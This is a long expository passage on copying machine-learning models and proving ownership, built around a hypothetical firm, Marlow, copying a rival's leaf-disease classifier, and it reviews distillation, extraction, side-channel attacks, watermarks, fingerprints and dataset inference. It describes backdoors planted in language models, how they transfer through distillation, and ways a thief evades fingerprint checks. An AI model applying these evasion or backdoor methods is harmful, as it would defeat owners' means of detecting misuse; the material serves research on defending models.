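An owner may also be able to remove a backdoor that he cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues took this approach in a 2025 paper cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). The title of the 2026 paper indicates that it distinguishes cryptographic backdoors from those an attacker plants through corrupted training data. The proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who controls the training or the finished model. Marlow can slip photographs into Fernhill's collection but has no say in how Fernhill trains, so the proofs do not guarantee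 that its backdoor would escape detection.

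## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

Marlow cannot realistically solve for the weights of Fernhill's classifier, but it can still train an approximate copy on the classifier's answers. Researchers have copied many image classifiers and some chatbot behaviour this way. It is harder to tell how much of a copy's ability came from the victim model, because the thief also uses its own starting network and data.

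### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Engineers call the answering model the teacher and the network that learns from its answers the student. Marlow first chooses inputs to send to the teacher. It can use its own leaf photographs, but a thief without suitable pictures has to send unrelated or artificial ones. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only 18 per cent used new pictures of the kind the victim model handles. They consider attacks with such pictures potentially the most threatening, because the pictures are now easy to gather.

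Marlow then collects Fernhill's answers, which include probabilities. Some services return only the most likely label. Every paper in the review that compared the two found that probabilities produced a better copy.

Next, Marlow trains the student to reproduce the stored answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out the usual loss function in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where their aim was to shrink large models of their own. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each label i and converts the scores into probabilities:

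qᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose Fernhill's classifier gives a leaf a score of 6 for blight, 2 for rust and 0 for scab. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, and at T = 4 they are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The probabilities at T = 4 give the student a much clearer signal that this leaf looks more like rust than scab, which the label "blight" alone would not show.

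If p is the teacher's list of probabilities, q the student's, and y the correct label, the student minimises

L = α·T²·H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α)·H(y, q(1)),

where H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ measures how badly q matches p, and α sets the balance between imitating the teacher and getting the right answer. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on imitation. Raising the temperature shrinks the imitation term's pull on the weights by roughly 1/T², and the factor T² restores it.

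Marlow sees probabilities, not scores, but it can get the same softened answers by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. It has no pathologists' labels, so it sets α = 1 and trains only to match Fernhill's answers. If Fernhill returned only the name of a disease, Marlow would train on those names as if they were correct.

Soft answers can teach a student about classes missing from its training images. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to classify handwritten digits using images that included no 3s. It at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because one constant was too low. Once they raised that constant, it recognised 98.6 per cent of them. They chose the correction that worked best on the test set, which inflates the result, but the student must still have learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's soft answers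 on other digits. This helps to explain why unrelated pictures can be useful to a thief.

### Right answers and matching answers

Marlow can judge its student by accuracy or by fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy as the share of test inputs that the student gets right, and fidelity as the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim model, even when that answer is wrong. In the example below, two students try to copy Fernhill's classifier.

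| Leaf | Correct disease | Fernhill | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blight | blight | blight | blight |
| 2 | rust | rust | rust | rust |
| 3 | mildew | rust | rust | mildew |
| 4 | scab | scab | mosaic | scab |
| 5 | mosaic | blight | blight | rust |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Fidelity | | | 80% | 60% |

Marlow would rather sell student B, but Fernhill could more easily prove that student A is a copy, because it repeats both of Fernhill's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues add a measure called joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models get right. Subtracting joint accuracy from fidelity gives the share of inputs on which both models make the same mistake, which is 40 per cent for student A and zero for student B.

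A model trained on another model's answers rarely reproduces its mistakes faithfully. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of clothing pictures using the original's starting weights and order of examples, which a real thief would not have. The copy and the original still agreed on only 93.7 per cent of test pictures, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. With different starting weights and order, agreement was 93.4 per cent. On images of random noise, it fell to about 60 per cent.

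Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 student models to copy each of three victim models. The students reproduced the victims' correct answers far better than their wrong ones, so a more accurate victim is easier to copy faithfully.

### Copying image classifiers

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019). The researchers trained four victim models, then queried each with 60,000 pictures drawn at random from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, without trying to match the pictures to the victim's task. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) independently repeated three of the four tests, with 100,000 queries each.

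| Victim's task | Victim's training images (Orekondy) | Accuracy, victim → copy (Orekondy) | Accuracy, victim → copy (Atli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 23,300 | 78.8% → 75.4% | 74.6% → 72.2% |
| 200 species of bird | 6,000 | 76.5% → 68.0% | 77.2% → 70.9% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 14,300 | 74.9% → 66.5% | – |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 34,100 | 58.1% → 47.7% | 71.1% → 53.5% |

The bird result is the most striking because only about 1 per cent of the species were also ImageNet categories. Atli and colleagues obtained similar results for objects and birds but a worse copy of the eye-disease model, which they attributed to differences between the two victim models' answers. They also copied a traffic-sign classifier; the copy was 94.8 per cent accurate, compared with 98.1 per cent for the original.

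In every case the thief sent more pictures than the owner had used for training, ten times more for the birds, so copying saved on expert labels but not on images. The thief also had a head start, because both the owner's model and the copy began as networks already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Orekondy and colleagues put the cost of a reasonable copy of one image-analysis service at as little as $30. The attack is still used as a benchmark, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks throughout its experiments.

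Atli and colleagues found that the attack weakened when the student's structure differed from the victim's, when the service returned only labels, and when the queries were less varied. They also built a filter that recognised up to 99 per cent of the unrelated pictures. But a thief with related pictures does better, and such a filter cannot distinguish his queries from a customer's, so it would let Marlow's leaf photographs through. Oliynyk and colleagues put less weight on matching structures and think a thief should choose one that suits the complexity of his data, whatever the victim's structure.

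Orekondy and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries by choosing each picture based on earlier answers. When their pool included the victim's own training images, this method needed 10,000 queries on the birds to match the result of 60,000 random ones, but it helped much less with unrelated pictures. Jagielski and colleagues later reduced the number further with MixMatch, a method in which the student also guesses labels for pictures that the thief never sends and trains on those guesses. With only 250 answers, their copy of a house-number classifier reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.3 for ordinary training on the same number of answers and 97.4 for the victim. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the copy reached 88.0 per cent, compared with 53.4 for ordinary training and 95.8 for the victim. These results depended on the generous assumption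 that the thief had all of the victim's training images and lacked only the labels.

A thief with no photographs can generate them. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks with artificial images usually took millions of queries, but theirs worked with fewer queries than the victim had training images. They made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast number of real pictures, so the thief in this "data-free" attack still benefits from other people's data.

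*Can't Steal?* (2022) compares the cost of training an image encoder with the cost of copying it. An image encoder is a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Training one on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours and $58.68 of computing. A copy that performed about as well took 37 minutes and $11.83, or about a thirtieth of the time and a fifth of the money. About $10 of the $11.83 paid for roughly 10,000 queries, at an assumed price of $1 per thousand. The comparison leaves out gathering data and designing the network, which are probably the larger costs for a firm like Fernhill.

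### How much the teacher adds

A student might have done nearly as well without the victim model, so researchers train an identical student without it and compare the two.

Hinton and colleagues copied their own models this way. Their small digit classifier made 146 errors when trained on correct labels alone and 74 when also trained to imitate a large network, which made 67. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of imitation, because the small network trained on labels alone had none of the usual safeguards against memorising its examples. Their speech-recognition test is a fairer comparison. A network trained normally identified 58.9 per cent of short sound segments, ten such networks voting together identified 61.1 per cent, and a single network of the same design trained to imitate the ten identified 60.8 per cent.

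Jagielski and colleagues ran a comparison closer to theft. Their victim model, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, placed the right label among its top five guesses for 97.2 per cent of ImageNet test pictures. The thief trained a student model on the victim's answers for ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, while a control student learned from the same pictures with ImageNet's ordinary labels. With all the pictures, the larger of two student designs scored 94.3 per cent when trained on the victim's answers and 93.7 per cent when trained on the ordinary labels. With a tenth of the pictures, the scores were 84.8 and 83.5 per cent.

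Training on the victim's answers therefore scored only about a point higher than training on existing labels. If Marlow had paid pathologists to label its own 50,000 leaves, Fernhill's service might have added little. The experiment is strong evidence that a thief can avoid the cost of labelling, but gives little reason to think he also gains the benefit of a billion private pictures.

The same research also separates the victim's contribution from that of an extra training exercise. A student trained on a tenth of the pictures, with ordinary labels, gave the right label as its first guess 61.2 per cent of the time. Adding an exercise that required no labels, working out how far a picture had been rotated, raised this to 62.5 per cent. Then replacing the ordinary labels with the victim's answers raised it to 64.5 per cent. The victim's answers therefore added 2 points, but comparing only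 the first and last figures would credit them with 3.3. The victim scored 84.2 per cent.

### Language models: style, facts and reasoning

A chatbot usually returns text without the probabilities behind it, so the copier trains a student to predict the teacher's words one after another. The copier usually starts with a base model, a network already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tunes it on the teacher's answers.

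In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on conversations that users had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT. Crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

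On tests with known answers, however, which covered general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time, while the imitator trained on the most data did so 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4 judged 98 per cent of that imitator's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57 per cent of the base model's. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge or much time could easily miss errors in the confident answers.

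A second set of students learned from about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts about subjects on Wikipedia. These students improved considerably on that test.

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |
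| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

The larger student closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between its base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill is feasible, but that copying everything would take an enormous and varied collection of answers or a better base model. They acknowledged that ChatGPT might have been trained on some of the test questions, and that better ways of choosing queries could change the result.

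This finding is less discouraging for someone who wants to copy reasoning. A general conversation is unlikely to contain the particular fact a test asks for, but a worked solution to a mathematics problem shows the student model each step, and a capable student may already know the facts involved. Teaching a model to reason about mathematics is therefore closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed.

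Base models have also improved. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes student models of 1.5 to 4 billion weights that learned from other models' answers, some of which included the full reasoning. Before this training, the smallest student, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, solved 67.3 per cent of the school problems in the GSM8K test and 32.6 per cent of the harder problems in MATH500. It is about the size of the smallest student in the 2023 experiments. Gemma-3-4B, another student, is more than twice as large but started at 38.1 per cent on GSM8K. If either scored 75 per cent after copying a rival's reasoning, the rival could have contributed at most about 8 points to the Qwen model but as many as 37 to Gemma. Measuring the rival's contribution therefore requires the starting score as well as the final one, and even then some of the gain might come from practising on such problems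 with any teacher.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) shows how much a control can change the result. Each student learned from a frozen copy of the same model, so the experiment involved no rival. Some teachers saw extra material, such as a clean solution to the problem, and a control teacher did not. On one set of 90 problems, only the clean solution appeared to help more than the control (p = 0.024), but correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value to 0.15, which is too high to rule out chance. In another comparison, students whose teacher saw a full reasoning trace beat the control, but by the hundredth training step all three versions had fallen below the untrained model.

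With the same weights, the untrained model in that study solved 82.2 per cent of problems when it could write out its reasoning and 40.2 per cent when it had to answer directly. A competitor who trains a base model on a rival's reasoning may thus be teaching it mainly to write out steps it could already perform. Gudibande and colleagues similarly thought that fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has. To measure what the rival contributed, researchers would have to train two identical students on the same problems, one with the rival's solutions and the other with correct solutions from the students' own base model.

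*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested how much is lost when a copier sees only text, by planting a backdoor in teacher models and measuring how strongly students picked it up. In one Qwen setting, students scored an average of 0.013 with no teacher, 0.398 with the teacher's text and 0.513 with full distillation, so text alone produced 77 per cent of the effect. In a Llama setting, it produced 49 per cent. Hiding the probabilities therefore weakens the transfer without preventing it, at least for this trait. Reasoning ability may not transfer in the same proportion.

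### Reading a model from its hardware

A thief who can observe the computer that runs a model may not need the model's answers to copy it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes several side channels. Different kinds of layer take different amounts of time to run, and the order in which a chip fetches data from memory can reveal the network's structure even when the owner has encrypted the weights. On a shared processor, another customer's program can check which parts of a mathematical library the model has just used and infer its layers.

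A chip's power consumption can reveal a model's weights. Many chips draw slightly more power when they process a number with more ones in binary. Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5. Multiplying it by an input of 1 gives 3 or 5 (11 or 101 in binary), which both contain two ones. Multiplying it by 3 gives 9 or 15 (1001 or 1111), which contain two and four ones. If the chip draws more power for the second input, the weight is probably 5. Because measurements are noisy, a real attacker takes many of them and keeps the guess that fits them best.

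In a laboratory attack called BarraCUDA, researchers recovered the weights of convolutional layers from the electromagnetic emissions of Nvidia graphics processors, with high accuracy according to the survey. Jagielski and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Batina and colleagues, that recovered networks of essentially any depth from a microprocessor's power consumption. These attackers learned far more than a customer could, but they needed to be near the chip or, for attacks through shared processors, to run a program on the same machine. Marlow's account with Fernhill gives it neither kind of access. Marlow would have a better chance if Fernhill sold a handheld leaf scanner with the model inside, because it could buy one and take it apart.

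A thief who recovers only a model's structure still needs its weights. He can give a student model the same structure and train it on the victim model's answers, which removes one of the handicaps that Atli and colleagues identified.

### From a laboratory copy to a product

Researchers usually train the victim model themselves on a public dataset, so they have the correct labels and can measure the copy's accuracy. Marlow has no labels, so it can check how often its student agrees with Fernhill's classifier but not how often either is right. It also cannot assume that its photographs are as hard to classify as those its customers will take. Oliynyk and colleagues found that thieves whose data was simpler than the victim's tended to overestimate how well their copies worked.

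A copy can also retain most of the victim's accuracy and still be a poor product. The eye-disease copy in *Knockoff Nets* kept 82 per cent of its victim's accuracy but graded fewer than half of the pictures correctly. Copies are sometimes more accurate than their victims. Orekondy and colleagues trained a copy of the object classifier on the victim's own training images, and it scored 82.6 per cent against the victim's 78.8. A thief would rarely have those images. For imitators of language models, Gudibande and colleagues expect the victim's ability to be a rough upper limit.

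These experiments scored copies on a fixed test, and none measured whether customers would switch. A competitor must also run the service cheaply, handle inputs that were not in the test set, and keep up with changes to the original. If Fernhill adds ten diseases, Marlow's copy will not recognise them until Marlow pays for another round of queries and retrains it.

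## Experiments on recognising copied weights and copied datasets

A thief who copies Fernhill's weight file gets the classifier's full accuracy at once, whereas training a student network on the classifier's answers produces new weights. The copied file also contains any mark or peculiarity that could identify it, so the thief must disguise it before selling it. Researchers study this by altering copies of their own models and trying to recognise them. Marks and fingerprints often survive the changes that engineers make for ordinary reasons, but they are much less likely to survive changes made by someone who knows how the test works. Tests for copied datasets can also lead to false accusations against honest developers.

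### How a holder disguises a copy

Someone with a stolen model can quantise it as well as fine-tune or prune it. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits, and a 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. They can also merge the stolen model with another of the same structure by combining the two models' weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the stolen model and 0.10 in the other, a merged model that is 20% stolen and 80% other has a weight of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18.

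The holder can also distil the stolen model into a new network, without paying for queries because he runs the model on his own machine. Distillation replaces every weight, but it takes more computation than the other methods and usually loses some accuracy.

Honest engineers do all of these things to make models smaller, cheaper or better suited to a task. Signs of pruning in Marlow's app would therefore be weak evidence that Marlow had something to hide.

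### A mark in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) hid a string of bits in one convolutional layer. Such a layer contains many small filters, which can be reordered without changing the network's function if the next layer is reordered to match. The team therefore used the average of the filters, a list of numbers w, which is the same in any order. The secret key is a matrix X of random numbers with one row per bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in w by the corresponding number in row j and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

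Suppose w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the key has two rows, (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) and (−0.5, 1.2, 0.3). The sums are 0.07 and −0.10, so the bits are 1 and 0. An owner who wants two 1s can add a tenth of the second row to w, giving (0.15, 0.02, 0.43). The sums are now 0.074 and 0.078, so both bits are 1. During training, the extra term in the loss function nudges the weights in this way.

Uchida and colleagues embedded a 256-bit mark in a layer whose averaged filters had 576 numbers. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. When they wrote the mark into an already trained network without further training on the task, the error rate had risen to 10.57 per cent by the time every bit was correct.

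The owner could still read all 256 bits of the mark after fine-tuning, and after someone had pruned 65 per cent of the layer's weights. With 80 per cent pruned, two bits were wrong. Adding a second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9 per cent of the original bits in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4 per cent in a layer with four times as many averaged weights.

Even the worst of these results would be strong evidence of copying. With a randomly drawn key, each bit read from an unrelated model has a one in two chance of being right. A mark with 30.9 per cent of its bits wrong has about 177 of 256 right, and the chance of an unrelated model matching that many is less than one in a billion. This assumes that the owner fixed both the key and the string in advance.

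The main limitation is that Fernhill cannot read such a mark through Marlow's paid service. Uchida and colleagues also warn that someone could rebuild the network with a different structure that computes the same function, which might make the mark unreadable. There is also no reason to expect a student model trained on the original model's outputs to carry the mark.

### A trigger set and the chance of a false match

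Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, designed a mark that an owner can check just by querying a network. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label and mixed them into the training data. The marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100 pictures and were almost as accurate as unmarked ones on ordinary images. On ImageNet, for example, accuracy fell from 66.64 to 66.51 per cent.

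The unmarked networks matched 7 of the 100 labels on a dataset with 10 classes, 1 on a dataset with 100 classes, and none on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Guessing would match 10, 1 and 0.1 labels on average, so these results are consistent with chance.

For Fernhill's 100 trigger photographs and 40 diseases, the chance that an independent model matches at least k labels is

P = Σ C(100, j) · (1/40)ʲ · (39/40)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 100,

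where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j photographs out of 100. The table compares this with a classifier that has only ten labels.

| Matches required | 40 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 98% |
| 10 | 1 in 4,700 | 55% |
| 15 | 1 in 32 million | 7% |
| 20 | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 1 in 500 |

The 95 matches in the first section's example would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁴. But the risk of a false accusation grows with the number of models Fernhill tests. If it checks 1,000 unrelated leaf apps and accuses anyone with ten matches, it has about a 19 per cent chance of accusing at least one honest developer. Requiring 15 matches makes that chance negligible.

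An independent model's expected score is 2.5 however it answers, even if it labels every strange picture "blight", because Fernhill drew the trigger labels at random without reference to the model's answers. The calculation fails if the owner relabels every trigger to one secret class, a common method that Chen and colleagues describe. If that class happened to be "blight", the same model would match all 100 triggers.

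Adi and colleagues then tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning. They assumed that the thief had as many training examples as the owner and made as many passes through them. Networks that had learned the trigger set from the start kept almost all of it. The mark was easier to remove from networks that learned the trigger set only after ordinary training, especially when the thief replaced the last layer and retrained the rest.

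Moving a model to a new task damaged the mark more. Jiang and colleagues argue that an owner's mark should survive when, for example, a customer buys a model trained on skin diseases and fine-tunes it for pneumonia. In the closest test by Adi and colleagues, a network trained on ImageNet and then retrained on ten classes of small pictures matched only 24 of the 100 trigger labels. Their formal rule requires nearly all the labels to match, so it would miss this copy. Yet with a thousand possible labels, the probability that an unrelated network would match 24 or more is below 10⁻⁴⁹. The mark therefore still identified the copy, and a threshold based on chance would have served the owner better than one based on the marked model's original score.

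Getting that result required restoring the network's original output layer, because the new one had different labels. An owner can do this only with the suspect model's weights, so checking a mark meant for black-box tests required white-box access once the thief changed the task.

A trigger set also becomes less reliable as evidence once Fernhill reveals its photographs in a dispute, because anyone with a copy of the model can then train that copy to respond differently to those photographs. Fernhill could keep several sets in reserve, but a model can learn only a limited number without losing accuracy.

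### Points near the decision boundary

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) introduces a fingerprint of the kind described in the first section, made of inputs near the model's decision boundary. The method finds each input by starting with any input and adjusting it step by step until the model's two highest class scores are close.

The photograph has to be neither too close to the boundary nor too far from it. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the gap between the scores for blight and rust by up to 0.1. A photograph with a gap of 0.01 may flip to the other label in a copy. One with a gap of 5 will keep its label, but most other competent leaf classifiers will give it the same label. A photograph with a gap of 0.3 keeps its label in the copy, while an independent model, whose boundary lies elsewhere, may well label it differently.

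Cao and colleagues needed about 76 seconds to find one such point for an ImageNet classifier, compared with 20 minutes for an older method that also tried to keep the changes invisible. They tested the fingerprint on copies altered by two kinds each of fine-tuning, retraining and compression, and on dozens of unrelated classifiers for each dataset. They report that it recognised the copies without flagging the unrelated models.

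Fernhill cannot calculate the chance of a false match from the number of labels here, because it did not choose the labels at random. If a leaf lies between blight and rust, most independent models will pick one of those two, so they might agree with Fernhill on half the points. At that rate, the chance of 70 or more matches in 100 points is about 1 in 25,000. If rivals trained on similar leaves agree 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 55 per cent. Both figures hold only if the matches are independent of each other, which is doubtful when many points lie on the same stretch of boundary. Fernhill would have to measure the agreement rate on independent models, and the result would depend on which models it chose.

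DeepJudge, the testing tool introduced in the first section, combines several comparisons because Chen and colleagues doubted that any single trait could identify every disguised copy. One comparison, the robustness distance, is the difference between the victim model's accuracy and the suspect's on images altered to fool the victim. If the victim still classifies 10 per cent of them correctly and the suspect 14 per cent, the distance is 0.04. An independent model that classifies 55 per cent correctly would score 0.45. Another measures the difference between the two models' output probabilities.

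With white-box access, the tool can also compare the outputs of individual units and whole layers. Comparing individual units makes sense only if the suspect model has the same layout as the original.

DeepJudge sets its thresholds from models known to be independent, then takes a vote among its comparisons. Chen and colleagues tested it on three image datasets and one of spoken commands, and report that it identified fine-tuned, pruned and extracted copies with either kind of access. They argue that a thief faces a dilemma, because the better the copy, the more it resembles the original. This argument is persuasive for altered weights but less so for students trained on a model's answers, because these students reproduce the victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes, as the previous section described.

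### Ordinary changes and deliberate evasion

Inventors of watermarks usually choose which attacks to test them against. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, instead tested many published watermarks for image classifiers against the same set of removal methods, and concluded that none was robust in practice. Some failed against known ways of deriving one model from another that their inventors had not tried. These results are stronger evidence than each inventor's own tests, but they cover only image classifiers and do not include methods published since.

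Tests on language models show a similar pattern. Most of the fingerprints tested are implanted by training. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, compared six methods on three open models. The table gives the percentage of fingerprint checks that succeeded for three of the older methods on two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. IF, one of the methods, trains a model to give set answers to secret instructions.

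| Change to the model | IF, Llama / Qwen | CTCC, Llama / Qwen | iSeal, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 62.1 | 10 / 100 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions | 80 / 0 | 94.7 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Merged, two parts marked model to eight parts other | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 20% pruned at random | 0 / 0 | 31.6 / 67.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 0 / 0 | 100 / 41.1 | 0 / 100 |

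A method can work on one model and fail on another, so its success rate on one model is a poor guide to how it will do on others. Some of the older methods may also have done poorly because of how the researchers set them up. iSeal succeeded in only 10 per cent of checks on the unmodified Llama model, which suggests that the mark was barely embedded in that model.

Hong and colleagues' own method, SimPrint, scored 100 in every test. It uses 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers, and trains the model to switch its usual answer on about half of them. The answers encode the owner's name in an error-correcting code of 24 symbols, with eight answers per symbol. The owner can recover the name as long as 2e + r ≤ 16, where e is the number of wrong symbols and r the number of unreadable ones, so the code tolerates up to eight wrong symbols if none are unreadable. If the switched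 answers are scattered at random, nearly every symbol contains at least one, so an unmarked model gets almost all 24 symbols wrong. Hong and colleagues ran these tests themselves, mostly on changes that an engineer might make without thinking about the fingerprint.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten other schemes against a host trying to evade them. The host has the model's weights and knows the fingerprinting method, but not the owner's secret choices. The paper also assumes he has no other model of equal quality, which is reasonable because he would otherwise have little need for the stolen one.

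Researchers found weaknesses shared by whole families of schemes. Some schemes rely on a memorised answer, which the model's host can detect and change because the model gives it with unusual confidence. Others use queries that look like random strings, which the host can filter out. Schemes that hide a statistical pattern in the model's responses may reveal it in ordinary conversation, where the host can learn and suppress it.

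An owner can respond by accepting looser matches, such as the secret word appearing anywhere in the response instead of at the beginning. This forces the host to distort more of the model's output. But many innocent models will also produce a secret word like "Paris" somewhere in a long answer. According to Nasery and colleagues, the host can recover most of the lost quality by changing only the answers that look memorised.

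Their abstract says that the attacks bypass all ten schemes "completely", but the detailed results give success rates of 100 per cent for eight schemes, 94 per cent for EditMF and 65 per cent for DSWatermark. The success rate is the share of fingerprint queries that fail, so 6 per cent of EditMF's queries and 35 per cent of DSWatermark's still worked, while none did for the other eight schemes. If unrelated models almost never pass such a query, a model that passes a few in a hundred could still be identified as a copy.

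Access to a model's weights would make copies much easier to recognise. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, cite an earlier comparison in which fingerprints read directly from a language model's weights were nearly perfect, while those based on its responses were less reliable. They suggest that separately trained models have weights different enough to identify them, and that much of this information is lost by the time the model produces text.

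Shao and colleagues replace words in a query with near-synonyms and measure how the response changes. They prove that, for a single unit and under a simplifying approximation, this sensitivity carries more than four times as much information about a weight as the output does. The theorem does not extend to a whole language model, but they report that the method beat earlier black-box fingerprints on a standard benchmark. They assume an opponent who may fine-tune the model or change its instructions, which is a weaker opponent than Nasery and colleagues assume.

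### Marked training samples and dataset inference

Fernhill can mark its photographs beforehand to catch a competitor who copies them. Its engineers might add a faint pattern to 3,000 of the 300,000 pictures and label all 3,000 "mosaic". A network trained on the collection learns to associate the pattern with that label.

To test Marlow's app, Fernhill submits 200 new leaves, each with and without the pattern. Suppose the pattern changes the diagnosis to mosaic for 60 leaves and away from mosaic for one. If the pattern had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the probability of such a lopsided result would be about 3 in 10¹⁷. However, a pattern that looks like a mosaic lesion would also change the diagnoses of a model trained without Fernhill's pictures, so Fernhill has to try the pattern on such models first. Marlow can defeat the test by finding and deleting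 the marked pictures.

Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in *Dataset Inference* (2021), needs no mark. It relies on the observation that training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. Fernhill would take some of its private training photographs and some leaf photographs that no one used for training. It would add more and more noise to each photograph until the suspect model's answer changed, and record how much noise that took. If the private photographs consistently need more noise than the others, the suspect model has probably learned from them, either directly or through a copied model.

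A difference in distance can arise without copying. Suppose Fernhill photographs its leaves in bright greenhouses and takes its comparison pictures in dim fields. If Marlow's staff also photographed leaves in bright greenhouses, their classifier would classify Fernhill's greenhouse pictures with higher confidence than its field pictures, even without being trained on any of Fernhill's pictures.

Szyller, Zhang, Liu and Asokan showed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) that the problem goes beyond a careless choice of comparison pictures. They proved that the method can produce false positives, wrongly identifying an independent model as stolen when it was trained on separate data from the same distribution, meaning data of the same kind gathered in the same way. Their experiments confirmed that the black-box version makes this mistake with high confidence. They also produced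 false negatives, or missed thefts, by training a model on stolen data in a way that evened out the data's distances from the decision boundary, which made the model somewhat less accurate.

The false positives matter most between competitors, because an honest rival in the same trade almost certainly has data resembling Fernhill's, while a firm in another trade is unlikely to. A low p-value shows that the suspect model responds differently to the two groups of pictures, but Fernhill still has to rule out similar data as the reason.

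*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The owner keeps part of the training set secret, adds noise to those pictures, and measures how accurately the suspect model restores them. Models tend to restore pictures they trained on more accurately than new ones. To make the measurement more stable, the researchers repeat it at 50 noise levels for each picture and use the 25th percentile of the errors.

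In one setting, the secret set contains 5,000 pictures. Suppose the threshold for each picture is set so that an innocent model restores about 50 of them (1 per cent) suspiciously well. The test requires a p-value below one in a million, which 90 such pictures (1.8 per cent) would satisfy. An innocent model that is slightly better than expected at restoring this kind of picture could therefore fail the test decisively.

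For this reason, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues add a second requirement, that the suspect's scores differ clearly from those of independent reference models. The references must have had no access to the secret pictures and no connection with the owner's model, and the test must be able to run on them. But they need not have been trained on similar pictures. If Fernhill used general-purpose image generators as references, an honest rival's leaf generator could stand out from them simply because it had been trained on leaves. A fair comparison would need models that other firms had trained on their own leaf photographs, and those firms may not want to share their models.

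## Experiments on false ownership claims

A company could falsely accuse a competitor of stealing its model. Most tests for copied models are designed on the assumption that the suspect may be dishonest but the accuser is honest. Researchers who dropped the assumption of an honest accuser found that anyone who has a model can forge an ownership mark for it within minutes, although a dated record usually exposes the forgery. But an accuser can also prepare evidence against models that nobody has trained yet, and the dates on that evidence will be genuine.

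### Forging a mark on someone else's model

A competitor, Marlow, that has the weights of Fernhill's model can add its own watermark to a copy, for example by fine-tuning it on 100 trigger photographs of its own. The copy then carries both firms' watermarks. Fernhill can answer Marlow's ownership claim by producing an original without Marlow's watermark, whereas Marlow can produce a version without Fernhill's watermark only if it has found a way to remove it.

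In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) studied ambiguity attacks, in which a forger claims ownership of a model without changing its weights. The forger searches for a key or trigger set that the finished model already satisfies. If Marlow forges a claim to Fernhill's model this way, Fernhill's original passes both Marlow's test and Fernhill's, so comparing versions of the model can't show who owns it.

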